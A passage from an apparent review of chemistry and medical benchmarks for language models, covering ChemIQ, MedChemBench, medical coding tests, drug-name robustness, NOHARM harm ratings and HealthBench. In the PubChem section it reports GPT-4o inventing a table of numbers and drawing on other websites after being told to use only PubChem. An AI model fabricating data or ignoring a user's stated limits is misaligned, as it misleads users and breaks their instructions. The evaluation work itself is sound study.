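Mirza and colleagues asked some of the models to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. For several models, the ratings were only weakly related to whether the answer was right. On questions about the safety of compounds, GPT-4's average confidence was 4.0 for the six it got wrong and 1.0 for the one it got right. Seven questions are far too few to measure calibration, but this pattern is bad for safety advice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings were better overall, but on questions about hazard symbols they averaged 2.0 for right answers and 1.83 for wrong ones, so a user could not have relied on them to decide which answers to check.

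Models that did well elsewhere often did no better than chance on the questions about chemists' preferences. The chemists in the original study agreed with each other reasonably well, so there was a pattern for a model to learn. But their preferences are judgments, not measurements, so matching them doesn't show that the chosen molecule would make a better drug.

### ChemIQ's generated questions

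In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) introduced ChemIQ, a narrower test with 816 program-generated questions about organic molecules. The questions have no answer options, so the model has to write a number, a name or a structure. Most of the molecules come from ZINC, a database of drug-like compounds. The answers mostly depend on the structure in the question, so new questions can replace any that leak.

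The questions cover eight kinds of task. This table shows five of them, with scores for GPT-4o, which doesn't write out reasoning before it answers, and for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. The models had no tools.

| Task | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Count the carbon atoms in a SMILES string | 4% | 92% |
| Find the shortest path between two marked atoms | 11% | 89% |
| Match the atoms in two SMILES strings for one molecule | 0% | 56% |
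| Write the product of a reaction | 18% | 56% |
| Write a molecule's systematic name | 0% | 29% |

To count carbons correctly, a model has to include both capital and lowercase Cs but skip the C in "Cl", which is part of the symbol for chlorine. ChEBI's string for caffeine, for example, has three capital Cs and five lowercase ones, and all eight are carbon atoms. The matching task is harder because the model has to work out which atom in one string corresponds to which in the other, as a chemist would with ChEBI's and HMDB's strings for caffeine.

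The other three tasks are counting rings, predicting a value from a pattern, and working out a structure from NMR data. Over all 816 questions, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 scored 50% to 57% at their highest reasoning settings. GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off scored 3% to 7%. More reasoning raised scores on every task, although Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from the last increases.

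The pattern task shows why the average score should be broken down. The model is given seven molecules with the same core and different halogen atoms at three positions, each with a score. A program assigned a random whole number to each halogen at each position, and a molecule's score is the sum of its three numbers. If swapping fluorine for chlorine at one position raises the score from 12 to 17, the same swap adds 5 in the other molecules too. All the reasoning models scored 95% to 100%, but solving the task is mostly algebra. The halogens' chemical properties don't affect the answer, so a perfect score is little evidence that a model can predict how a real drug's properties change with its structure.

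From NMR spectra, the reasoning models found the right structure for 73% to 94% of small molecules (those with at most ten atoms other than hydrogen), compared with 20% to 30% for models without reasoning. For larger molecules, Runcie and colleagues also supplied two-dimensional spectra showing which atoms are near each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, solved ten of 50, including one with 25 atoms other than hydrogen. All the spectra were simulated and lacked the noise and impurities of real samples.

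### Accepting any valid name

The naming task depends on an unusually good scoring rule, because a molecule can have several correct systematic names. For example, "1,3,7-trimethylpurine-2,6-dione" and "3,7-dihydro-1,3,7-trimethyl-1H-purine-2,6-dione" are both names for caffeine. Earlier benchmarks usually accepted only the name in PubChem, which a particular program generates according to its settings.

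Runcie and colleagues ran each model's answer through OPSIN, a program that converts systematic names into structures, and counted the answer as correct if the structure matched the molecule in the question. By this measure, o3-mini could name 29% of the molecules and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 44%. The models rarely wrote the officially preferred name, so an exact-match rule would have scored nearly all of them close to zero and wrongly suggested that they could not name molecules.

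OPSIN fails to read about 1% of names and misreads about 0.2%. These error rates are small compared with the margin of error of about 9 points on 100 molecules. A more important limit is that the rule doesn't test whether a name follows naming conventions, so a chemist who needs the preferred name for a publication would still have to check it.

The researchers then generated extra molecules to find out why naming failed. When six functional groups (small clusters of atoms, such as an alcohol) were attached to a single ring, o3-mini named about 80% of the molecules correctly at its two higher settings. It was also at least 80% accurate at numbering the positions on single rings, but only about 20% accurate on naphthalene and quinoline, in which two rings share a side. The weakness is therefore mainly in fused rings like these, which are common in drugs. A fixed set of exam questions would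 rarely contain enough molecules that differ only in their rings to isolate this cause.

### Shortcuts, repeated runs and tools

Some of o3-mini's success at finding paths came from a shortcut. When the SMILES string followed the standard order, it always began at one of the two marked atoms, so the position of the other mark nearly gave the answer. With the atoms in random order, the model's accuracy fell by about 40%. For atom matching, the score was 62% when the two strings followed similar rules and 50% when both were random. The molecules were the same kind in each case, so these drops measure how much the models relied on how the strings were written.

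The results still suggest that the models work with the structure to some extent. Mirza and colleagues found that scores on ChemBench did not depend on how complex a molecule was, and took this as a sign that models were not reasoning about structures. In ChemIQ, o3-mini matched fewer atoms correctly as molecules grew larger, as one would expect of a model that works through the atoms. But shortcuts may also fail more often on larger molecules, so this is not proof.

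Reliability was another problem. In five runs, o3-mini at its highest setting answered 33% of the questions correctly every time, missed 29% every time, and was inconsistent on the other 38%. Nearly 10% of its prompts never got a reply, even after Runcie and colleagues resubmitted them, and most of these were for hard tasks. DeepSeek R1 had trouble with the answer format. Its score rose from 24% to 50% when a program searched its replies for the answer, so about a third of its apparent failures were formatting errors.

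Tools closed part of the gap, raising the score of OpenAI's o4-mini, at a medium setting, from 51.7% to 65.7% when it could run Python code. It used the chemistry program RDKit to count atoms and find paths, as a chemist with a computer would. RDKit can't write systematic names, but o4-mini used it to list each molecule's atoms and their properties, and its naming score rose from 17.5% to 27.5%.

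### Looking up answers in PubChem

ChemIQ's code tool helped with calculation, but many laboratory questions require a database. *Evaluation of search-enabled pretrained Large Language Models on retrieval tasks* (Sze and Hassoun, March 2025) tested whether GPT-4o with web search could retrieve data from PubChem. Sze and Hassoun took eight search procedures from a published guide. One finds the genes and proteins that interact with losartan, a blood pressure drug. Another finds the versions of valsartan, a related drug, that differ in three-dimensional arrangement or isotopes. The researchers carried out each procedure on PubChem's website to get the correct answer.

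GPT-4o did not answer any of the eight questions completely and correctly. Three answers were partly right, including one that listed seven of 14 drugs, and four were wrong. For the eighth, it told the user to visit PubChem, and when Sze and Hassoun improved the prompt, it made up a table of numbers. It also took information from other websites after they had told it to use only PubChem.

The researchers then had GPT-4o write web addresses that programs can use to request data from PubChem, instead of finding the answers itself. According to their summary table, it was right in three of the five cases they could judge, though the running text has four. Sze and Hassoun conclude that writing a query is a better use of the model than direct search. That is good advice, but the addresses did not always give the same data as the website. Of the three procedures with a working address, only one,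 a search for molecules with a shape similar to losartan's, would have returned the same answer as the site.

This is an old case study of one model on eight tasks. GPT-4o could not run the queries it wrote, so the researchers had to check them by hand. Current agents can run a query, read the error message and try again.

Scale Labs and the company Phylo tested agents of this newer kind on DrugDiscoveryBench, a set of 82 tasks in early drug discovery. The agents have to retrieve patents, papers and database records, then analyze them. When the testers supplied the expert's sequence of steps and the right tools, but not the answer, 76 tasks became solvable. Scale Labs concludes that agents mainly fail at planning. But a list of steps also specifies which database to use and how to filter it, so the result doesn't distinguish poor planning from poor knowledge of the sources. Agents also commonly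 dropped a condition halfway through, such as restricting the results to one disease.

### MedChemBench's questions from papers and patents

A database can record how strongly a molecule blocks its target, but it usually doesn't record why a team chose that molecule over another. In November 2026, OpenAI released MedChemBench, a benchmark about such choices, and announced it in *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* The benchmark has 99 problems from 117 papers and patents, with 761 different molecular structures. Most problems describe a drug project at a certain point, including its target, goals and some results, and hide what happened next.

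*OpenAI's MedChemBench Tests Whether AI Can Really Reason Through Drug Discovery* (Faisal, 2026) gives these results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which ran without tools at the highest reasoning setting shared by all eleven tested models.

| Part | Share of available credit |
|---|---|
| Building molecular structures | 95.4% |
| Ranking and choosing compounds | 50.4% |
| Predicting properties | 47.0% |
| **All parts, including scientific explanation** | **84.5%** |

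The overall score hides the two weak parts because they carry little of the credit. Choosing compounds and predicting properties could account for at most about 31% of the total, even if the model had earned every point for scientific explanation. If the four parts had equal weight, its overall score would be no higher than 73.2%. Yet 48 of the 99 problems are about choosing a lead compound, the molecule a team decides to develop further. Much of the credit in those problems presumably goes to structures and explanations rather than the choice.

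EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Leads MedChemBench With 84.5% Score* (2026) attributes the same strengths and weaknesses to GPT-6 Astra, the previous version. This matters little to the argument because GPT-6 Astra scored nearly as high, at 83.3% overall. With only 99 problems, the newer version's 1.2-point lead could easily be due to chance. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 58.2%, is much too large to be explained by chance.

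IT之家's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026) describes a problem that accounts for some of the improvement. Models had to join a central structure to two side groups and keep a ring of 18 atoms. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all ten attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna failed every time. Sol produced a ring of only 15 atoms, and Luna left the molecule in two separate pieces.

Another problem concerns three compounds that block PRMT5, a protein of interest in cancer research. The model must predict how strongly each one works in cells, how easily it crosses cell barriers, and how fast liver enzymes break it down. In the experiments, compound 23 worked at a lower concentration, but compound 24 crossed the barriers more easily and lasted longer. A chemist who looked only at strength would choose compound 23, although compound 24 might work better as a drug. Software can easily detect a misdrawn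 ring, but missing a trade-off like this could waste months of laboratory work.

OpenAI warns that the results do not establish whether models can discover drugs. The models may have seen the papers in training, and they had only one attempt at each answer and could not run experiments. OpenAI also considers the benchmark close to saturation, meaning that the best models have little left to gain, even though half the credit is missing in two parts. One possible reason is that measured properties vary between experiments and often can't be predicted from a structure, so full marks may be impossible. Testing medicinal chemists on the same problems would show how much of the missing half is attainable. OpenAI has proposed a version in which agents can look up information, run calculations and revise their work.

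Earlier scores published under the name MedChemBench are not comparable with the November scores. In September 2026, Vellum listed GPT-6 Astra at 49.3% on an internal OpenAI test with that name, 34 points below its November score. In June, Aesop Academy (2026) gave 25.1% for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra's two scores must differ mostly because of the questions, the scoring or the settings, so a chart combining these scores would show progress that no model had made.

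### Which weaknesses have closed

Models have improved most clearly at working with molecular structures. GPT-4o could do very little of this in ChemIQ, but by November 2026, OpenAI's best model earned over 95% of the credit for building complicated structures in MedChemBench. MedChemBench supplies diagrams and pieces to assemble, so this result doesn't prove that the model could solve every ChemIQ puzzle. But structures are no longer the main obstacle in the drug problems that OpenAI chose.

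Models improved earlier on NMR tasks, at least for small molecules. The best models did poorly at counting NMR signals in ChemBench, but in ChemIQ, Gemini 2.5 Pro could work out the structures of most small molecules from their spectra. Larger molecules remained difficult. The leading models of 2025 were also far from reliable on ChemInsight, whose linked questions require several correct steps in a row.

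Progress in planning how to make a molecule is harder to judge. Lin (2026) tested models on retrosynthesis, the task of finding simpler starting materials for a target molecule. Many scored very high on USPTO-50K, a standard set of reactions from US patents, but much lower on 100 new molecules that experts had annotated. Lin attributes the high scores on the older set to leaked data. Leakage is likely with such a widely used dataset, but the new molecules may also be harder.

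Neither ChemIQ's accuracy scores nor the four parts of MedChemBench measure overconfidence. A model could be much better at chemistry than GPT-4 and still be no better at recognizing its mistakes.

Models are still weak at choosing between compounds. GPT-6.2 Astra's 50.4% is not comparable with the near-random results on ChemBench's preference questions, because a model that guesses between two molecules is right about half the time, while one that guesses at a ranking of several compounds may score much lower. GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore be much better at this than the models tested on ChemBench. Running it on ChemBench's 1,000 pairs would test this, and would be inexpensive because each answer is a single choice.

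## Benchmarks for medicine

The answers to medical questions usually have to come from a database or an expert, whereas a program can compute many chemistry answers from a molecule's structure. Medical databases are good sources of questions about codes, names and drug facts, but they don't record what a doctor should do for a particular patient.

### Medical vocabularies and exam questions

Each of these sources can fill a question template:

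| Source | What it records | Possible question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMLS (Unified Medical Language System) | which terms and codes in different vocabularies mean the same thing | What is the everyday term for myocardial infarction? | heart attack |
| SNOMED CT | clinical terms in a hierarchy, linked by relations | Which organ does nephritis affect? | kidney |
| ICD-10-CM | over 70,000 codes for diagnoses and injuries, used in the US for billing and statistics | What is the code for unspecified low back pain? | M54.50 |
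| RxNorm | names and codes of medicines | What is the generic name of Advil? | ibuprofen |
| DrugBank | drugs, their targets and their interactions | Does ciprofloxacin interact with tizanidine? | yes |

Treating missing facts as false is especially dangerous in medicine, because the answer key would mark two drugs as safe together whenever DrugBank lists no interaction between them. *FDARxBench* (2026) reduces this problem by basing each question on a single drug label approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Some questions are about things the label doesn't mention, and the model should decline to answer those.

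Many well-known medical benchmarks use exam questions instead. An exam question can describe a patient and ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, which no field in these databases contains. Examiners have also written the answer and the wrong options. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) report in *MedHELM* that about 64% of health care evaluations of language models cover only licensing exams and diagnosis, while 5% use real patient records. Models now score up to about 99% on MedQA, so it can hardly distinguish between the best ones. Exams also leave out much of a hospital's daily work, such as assigning billing codes.

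### Billing codes from memory

The simplest medical coding test gives a model the official description of a code and asks for the code. Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues ran this test in December 2023 for *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (2024), using codes from a year of records at New York's Mount Sinai hospitals and descriptions from UMLS.

| Code system | Codes tested | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
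|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-9-CM (older diagnosis codes) | 7,697 | 45.9% | 1.2% |
| ICD-10-CM | 15,950 | 33.9% | 1.5% |
| CPT (procedures) | 3,673 | 49.8% | 2.6% |

Some of the wrong codes were close in meaning to the right ones. In an example from Mount Sinai's *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024), GPT-4 produced the code for "nodular prostate" instead of the one for "nodular prostate without urinary obstruction". Others made no sense. For nearly all the models, the wrong procedure code repeated most often was the one for measuring porphyrins, a group of pigments, in urine.

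Text similarity alone would have hidden how badly the worst model, Llama 2, performed. Only 1.5% of the ICD-10-CM codes it generated were correct, but when Soroush and colleagues compared the descriptions of the generated codes with those of the correct codes, its average BERTScore was 0.774.

The choice of codes mattered even more. Two doctors reviewed GPT-4's answers for 200 ICD-10-CM codes, sampled to favor frequently used ones, and 78.0% were right or equivalent. Accepting equivalent codes accounts for at most about 11 points of the 78.0%, so GPT-4 was far better at common codes than at the full list, where it scored 33.9%. The higher score is the better guide to a hospital's daily workload, but the lower one is more relevant to rare diagnoses.

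Models still had trouble writing medical codes from memory in October 2026. In one experiment in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026), a model could request the descriptions of all the correct codes, but not the codes themselves, and its F1 score was only 44 out of 100. A system that looked codes up in an index of descriptions did better.

The paper gives "M54.50" as an example of an invented code, where the answer key has "M54.5". But M54.50 has been the US code for unspecified low back pain since October 2021, when M54.5 stopped being valid for billing. The answer key probably follows an older release of the codes, so some of the model's answers marked as errors may be correct current codes.

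*Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) reports that training on medical coding examples raised Llama 3 70B's F1 on exact ICD-10-CM codes from 0.180 to 0.704. The trained model scored 0.864 when only the broad category had to be right, so many of its errors were in the finer details of the codes. The test notes were synthetic, and real ones may be harder.

Choosing a code from search results is easier than recalling one. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, 28 of 33 models had F1 scores above 0.8 when they chose codes this way for 437 Brazilian Portuguese phrases. The codes came from ICPC-2, a primary care vocabulary much smaller than ICD-10-CM.

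### Codes for real hospital notes

Human coders usually start from a discharge summary rather than a code's official description. They decide which conditions affected the patient's care and follow rules about which codes belong together. For a patient who broke a wrist falling off a ladder at home, they may need separate codes for the injury, the fall and the place.

In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this task on notes from MIMIC-IV, a collection of records from one US hospital. They grouped codes by frequency in the training notes: rare (up to 100 occurrences), uncommon (up to 1,000) and common (more than 1,000). They drew 150 notes across these groups and separately tested codes for injuries and their causes on 153 notes. Scores are F1, which ranges from 0 to 1.

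| System | All codes: rare | Uncommon | Common | Injuries and causes: rare | Uncommon | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD, a classifier trained on MIMIC-IV | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.656 | 0.256 | 0.375 | 0.435 |
| CodeSeeker with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.607 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with nine lookup tools | 0.354 | 0.425 | 0.577 | 0.276 | 0.363 | 0.280 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 without tools | 0.182 | 0.285 | 0.498 | 0.142 | 0.249 | 0.050 |

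CodeSeeker, which follows a fixed series of steps, has the highest average over the first three columns (0.55, compared with 0.45 for PLM-ICD). A hospital that chose it for that reason would get almost no correct injury codes. The software around the model is mainly at fault, since the same model did much better when given tools it could use in any order.

Even with those tools, 66% to 86% of the injury and cause codes the model missed, depending on the type, never appeared in its search results. The code for the place of an accident is easy to miss because the coding rules require it even when nothing in the note prompts a search. PLM-ICD's lead on common codes may not hold at other hospitals, because it was trained on notes from the hospital that supplied the test data.

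### Brand names and drug endings

Exam questions overwhelmingly use generic drug names, though patients often use brand names. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces RABBITS, which tests whether the choice of name affects language models' answers. The team extracted 2,271 generic drugs with 6,961 brand names from RxNorm, and experts chose one brand for each generic. A program then swapped the names in questions from MedQA and MedMCQA. Two physicians removed questions that the swap made wrong or unclear, leaving 378 from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA.

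Replacing generic drug names with brand names lowered accuracy by about 4% on average. Llama 3 70B, for example, fell from 76.6% to 69.7%. Yet the larger models were over 97% accurate when asked directly to match brand and generic names, so they could link the two names but did not always do so when answering other questions.

Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized the questions, but some of their evidence suggests otherwise. They found matching text in Dolma, a public training dataset, for 99.21% of MedQA's test questions and 34.13% of MedMCQA's. If memorized wording were the main cause, scores should have fallen more on MedQA, but they fell more on MedMCQA. They also found that brand names are less common than generic names in training text, which may be a better explanation.

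These results are from 2024, but newer models also rely on the form of a drug's name. Many generic names end in a syllable or two that shows the drug's class, such as "-cillin" for penicillins. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached real endings to invented stems to make names such as "dimicillin". They asked ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, what each drug was. One option was "non-existent drug", but a real ending made models more likely to choose the class it implied. This effect was stronger in the larger models.

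Guessing a drug's class from the ending of its name is reasonable, and a pharmacist would do it too, but it is risky to treat the guess as knowledge of that particular drug. Mo and colleagues also studied 653 real drugs and found that Qwen2.5-7B relied mainly on the ending for 206 of them and on the whole name for 157. Benchmark makers who test drug classes should therefore include some invented names with the same endings. A model that classifies the invented drugs just as confidently may be relying only on the endings.

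### What a drug treats and who must not take it

An average score over drug facts can combine harmless gaps in a model's knowledge with dangerous ones. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) takes its facts from PrimeKG, the knowledge graph that Yang and colleagues used to write distractors for exam questions. PrimeKG's drug facts come from DrugCentral, a curated database. They include indications, the diseases a drug is approved to treat, and contraindications, the conditions that make a drug dangerous. For example, the antibiotic ciprofloxacin can worsen myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles.

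Rayeed and colleagues tested five sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on 600 facts of each kind. Each question listed the right disease and four random ones, so a guess would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | Indications | Unapproved uses | Contraindications | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.5% | 28.5% | 22.2% | 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 49.8% | 35.8% | 27.2% | 37.6% |

The larger model's average is ten points higher, but it still scores close to chance on facts that protect patients, such as contraindications. The researchers suggest that models have too little text to learn from, since Wikipedia mentions 20.3% of the indications they checked but only 9.8% of the contraindications. This can't fully explain the gap, because even on facts that Wikipedia mentions, Qwen2.5-14B scored 84.2% for indications and 40.0% for contraindications.

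The answer key may be part of the problem. Human readers checked sentences that mention the contraindications and found that over 80% were warnings or precautions, and only about a tenth were formal prohibitions. PrimeKG labels them all as contraindications, so drugs that only call for caution may be marked in the key as drugs that should never be used.

Rayeed and colleagues also tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on harder questions, giving them a passage from the drug's FDA label instead of one from Wikipedia and PubMed. The change raised accuracy on contraindications from 40.0% to 55.8% when the label named the condition, but lowered it by 4.9 points when the label didn't. Over all 346 questions, accuracy rose by only about 3 points. All the models tested were small and open, so the leading models of late 2026 may do much better.

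### NOHARM's cases and harm ratings

A benchmark can also score each error by the harm it could do, as Wu and colleagues do in NOHARM. Its cases come from clinical consultations, not a database. In each one, a primary care doctor asks a specialist for written advice about a patient.

Wu and colleagues built the benchmark in four steps:

1. Doctors picked 149 candidates from 4,356 consultations at Stanford and changed details that could identify patients. Specialists approved 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties.
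2. Eight language models suggested good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. A physician merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249.
3. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action independently from 1 to 9.
4. Language models compare a tested model's advice with the rated actions.

The rating determines both the kind of error and its severity:

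| Rating | Error | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | leaving the action out (omission) | severe, moderate or mild |
| 4 to 6 | none, because the benefit is uncertain | – |
| 3, 2 or 1 | recommending the action (commission) | mild, moderate or severe |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. If they disagree, the error moves down one level. In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a dangerous reaction to the drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and sending her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given as the weaker example, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs.

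The 2026 version counts a moderate harm as 8 mild ones and a severe harm as 24. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because small changes to them left the ranking of models nearly the same, not because they estimate suffering. A stable ranking doesn't show that the weights are right.

The scoring would still suit a test built from a database, because it needs only a list of possible answers and a severity rating for each. Suppose a question asks what a doctor should know before prescribing a drug, and the answer key lists ten minor facts and one life-threatening contraindication. A model that gives all ten minor facts but omits the contraindication covers 10 of 11 facts, or 91%. With Wu and colleagues' weights, it earns 10 of 34 points, or 29%. Experts could rate types of fact instead of each fact, but they would first need to separate prohibitions from precautions.

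### How often the advice was harmful

In the December 2025 version, Wu and colleagues tested 31 models. The best made at least one severe error in about 9% of cases, and the worst in 22%. Whether every model beats doing nothing depends on the measure, so a hospital should want both the total number of severe errors and the share of cases with at least one. An imaginary adviser that always recommended doing nothing made 29 severe errors over the 100 cases, while the two worst models made about 40 each. But the adviser's errors were spread over more cases, so every model had a lower share of cases with a severe error.

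Omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, made up 76.6% of the severe errors. This partly reflects how the list of actions was made, since recommending actions at random gave 63.9%. Wu and colleagues also warn that the strict grading often counts an implied action as missing. Omissions still matter in practice because a doctor can question a bad recommendation on the page but may not notice that a needed one is missing.

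General benchmarks correlated only moderately with the safety score, at 0.61 for GPQA Diamond and 0.64 for LMArena, which ranks models by users' preferences. Even LMArena accounts for only about 41% of the variation in safety. MedQA had no significant correlation with safety, and none of the general or medical benchmarks predicted how complete a model's advice was.

The 2026 version also tested for contamination. Systems that search medical sources did better than general models, and this time every model did better than the do-nothing adviser.

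### Physicians working with AI

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study with 101 physicians in April 2026. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary resources such as web search, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked, including AI. The order varied between physicians, and the same automatic grader scored all 606 plans with the same rubrics.

Access to AI significantly improved the physicians' plans, but they missed much of the benefit. The chat records cover 222 cases from 72 of the physicians, who sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case. The physicians left many of GPT-5.4's good recommendations out of their final plans. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's.

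This is good evidence that AI can help doctors write more complete plans for such cases. Because of the randomization, the difference between the assigned conditions can't be explained by better doctors choosing to use AI. But plans score higher when they state every expected action, so some of the improvement may come from writing down routine advice that a doctor would have given the patient anyway.

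### MedHELM's categories and HealthBench's worst replies

Separating results by task exposes other weaknesses. For MedHELM, 29 clinicians helped to define 121 medical tasks in five categories, and Bedi and colleagues covered the categories with 35 benchmarks. In 2025, nine models had these average scores:

| Category | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 0.76 | 0.89 |
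| Writing clinical notes | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Help with medical research | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | 0.53 | 0.63 |

Assigning billing codes was one of the tasks the models did worst on. DeepSeek R1 won the largest share of comparisons with other models (66%), but o3-mini had the highest average score (0.77, against 0.75 for DeepSeek R1), so the top model depends on whether models are ranked by comparisons won or by average score.

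Bedi and colleagues suggest that models are better at free text than at structured reasoning, but the scoring could explain part of this difference. A panel of three language models graded the free text, while many structured tasks had a single right answer. The panel agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other (0.47 against 0.43). But these figures come from only 56 replies, and BERTScore agreed with clinicians nearly as well as the panel did (0.44). The category scores are therefore more useful for comparing models on one kind of work than for deciding which kind of work models do best.

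HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. A model may usually answer a question well but occasionally answer the same one with terrible advice, so HealthBench also takes several replies to each question and counts only the worst. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that scores fell by a third under this measure, even though leading models had doubled their average scores within a year.

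A score based on the worst of several replies has to be reported with the number of replies. If each reply independently has a 5% chance of containing dangerous advice, the chance of at least one dangerous reply in 16 is 56%. Scoring the worst of 16 replies overstates the risk to a patient who asks once, but it is useful for evaluating a service that thousands of people will ask the same question.

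### From a correct answer to patient care

A correct billing code shows only that the model matched a condition to the right entry, not that the patient had the condition or that it affected their care. Yock and colleagues note that some MIMIC-IV codes refer to conditions that the note never mentions, so a model could match the answer key with a code that the record doesn't support. Before using such a system, a hospital could run it on its own recent notes, without acting on the results, and have coders investigate each disagreement.

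A model that knows ciprofloxacin is dangerous for patients with myasthenia gravis may still miss the danger in a long record that gives only the drug's brand name. RABBITS shows this kind of gap directly, since models that could match brand names to generic names still scored lower when the names were swapped inside a case. A better test would put the drug and the disease in different parts of a realistic record, then ask for a treatment plan in a question that mentions neither.

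After making a correct diagnosis, a doctor still has to order the right tests, choose a treatment the patient can take, and arrange follow-up. Many of the omissions in NOHARM occurred in these steps. Good advice also helps only if someone acts on it, and the physicians in the randomized study often did not. The study measured written plans, so finding out whether patients do better would require a trial that follows them.
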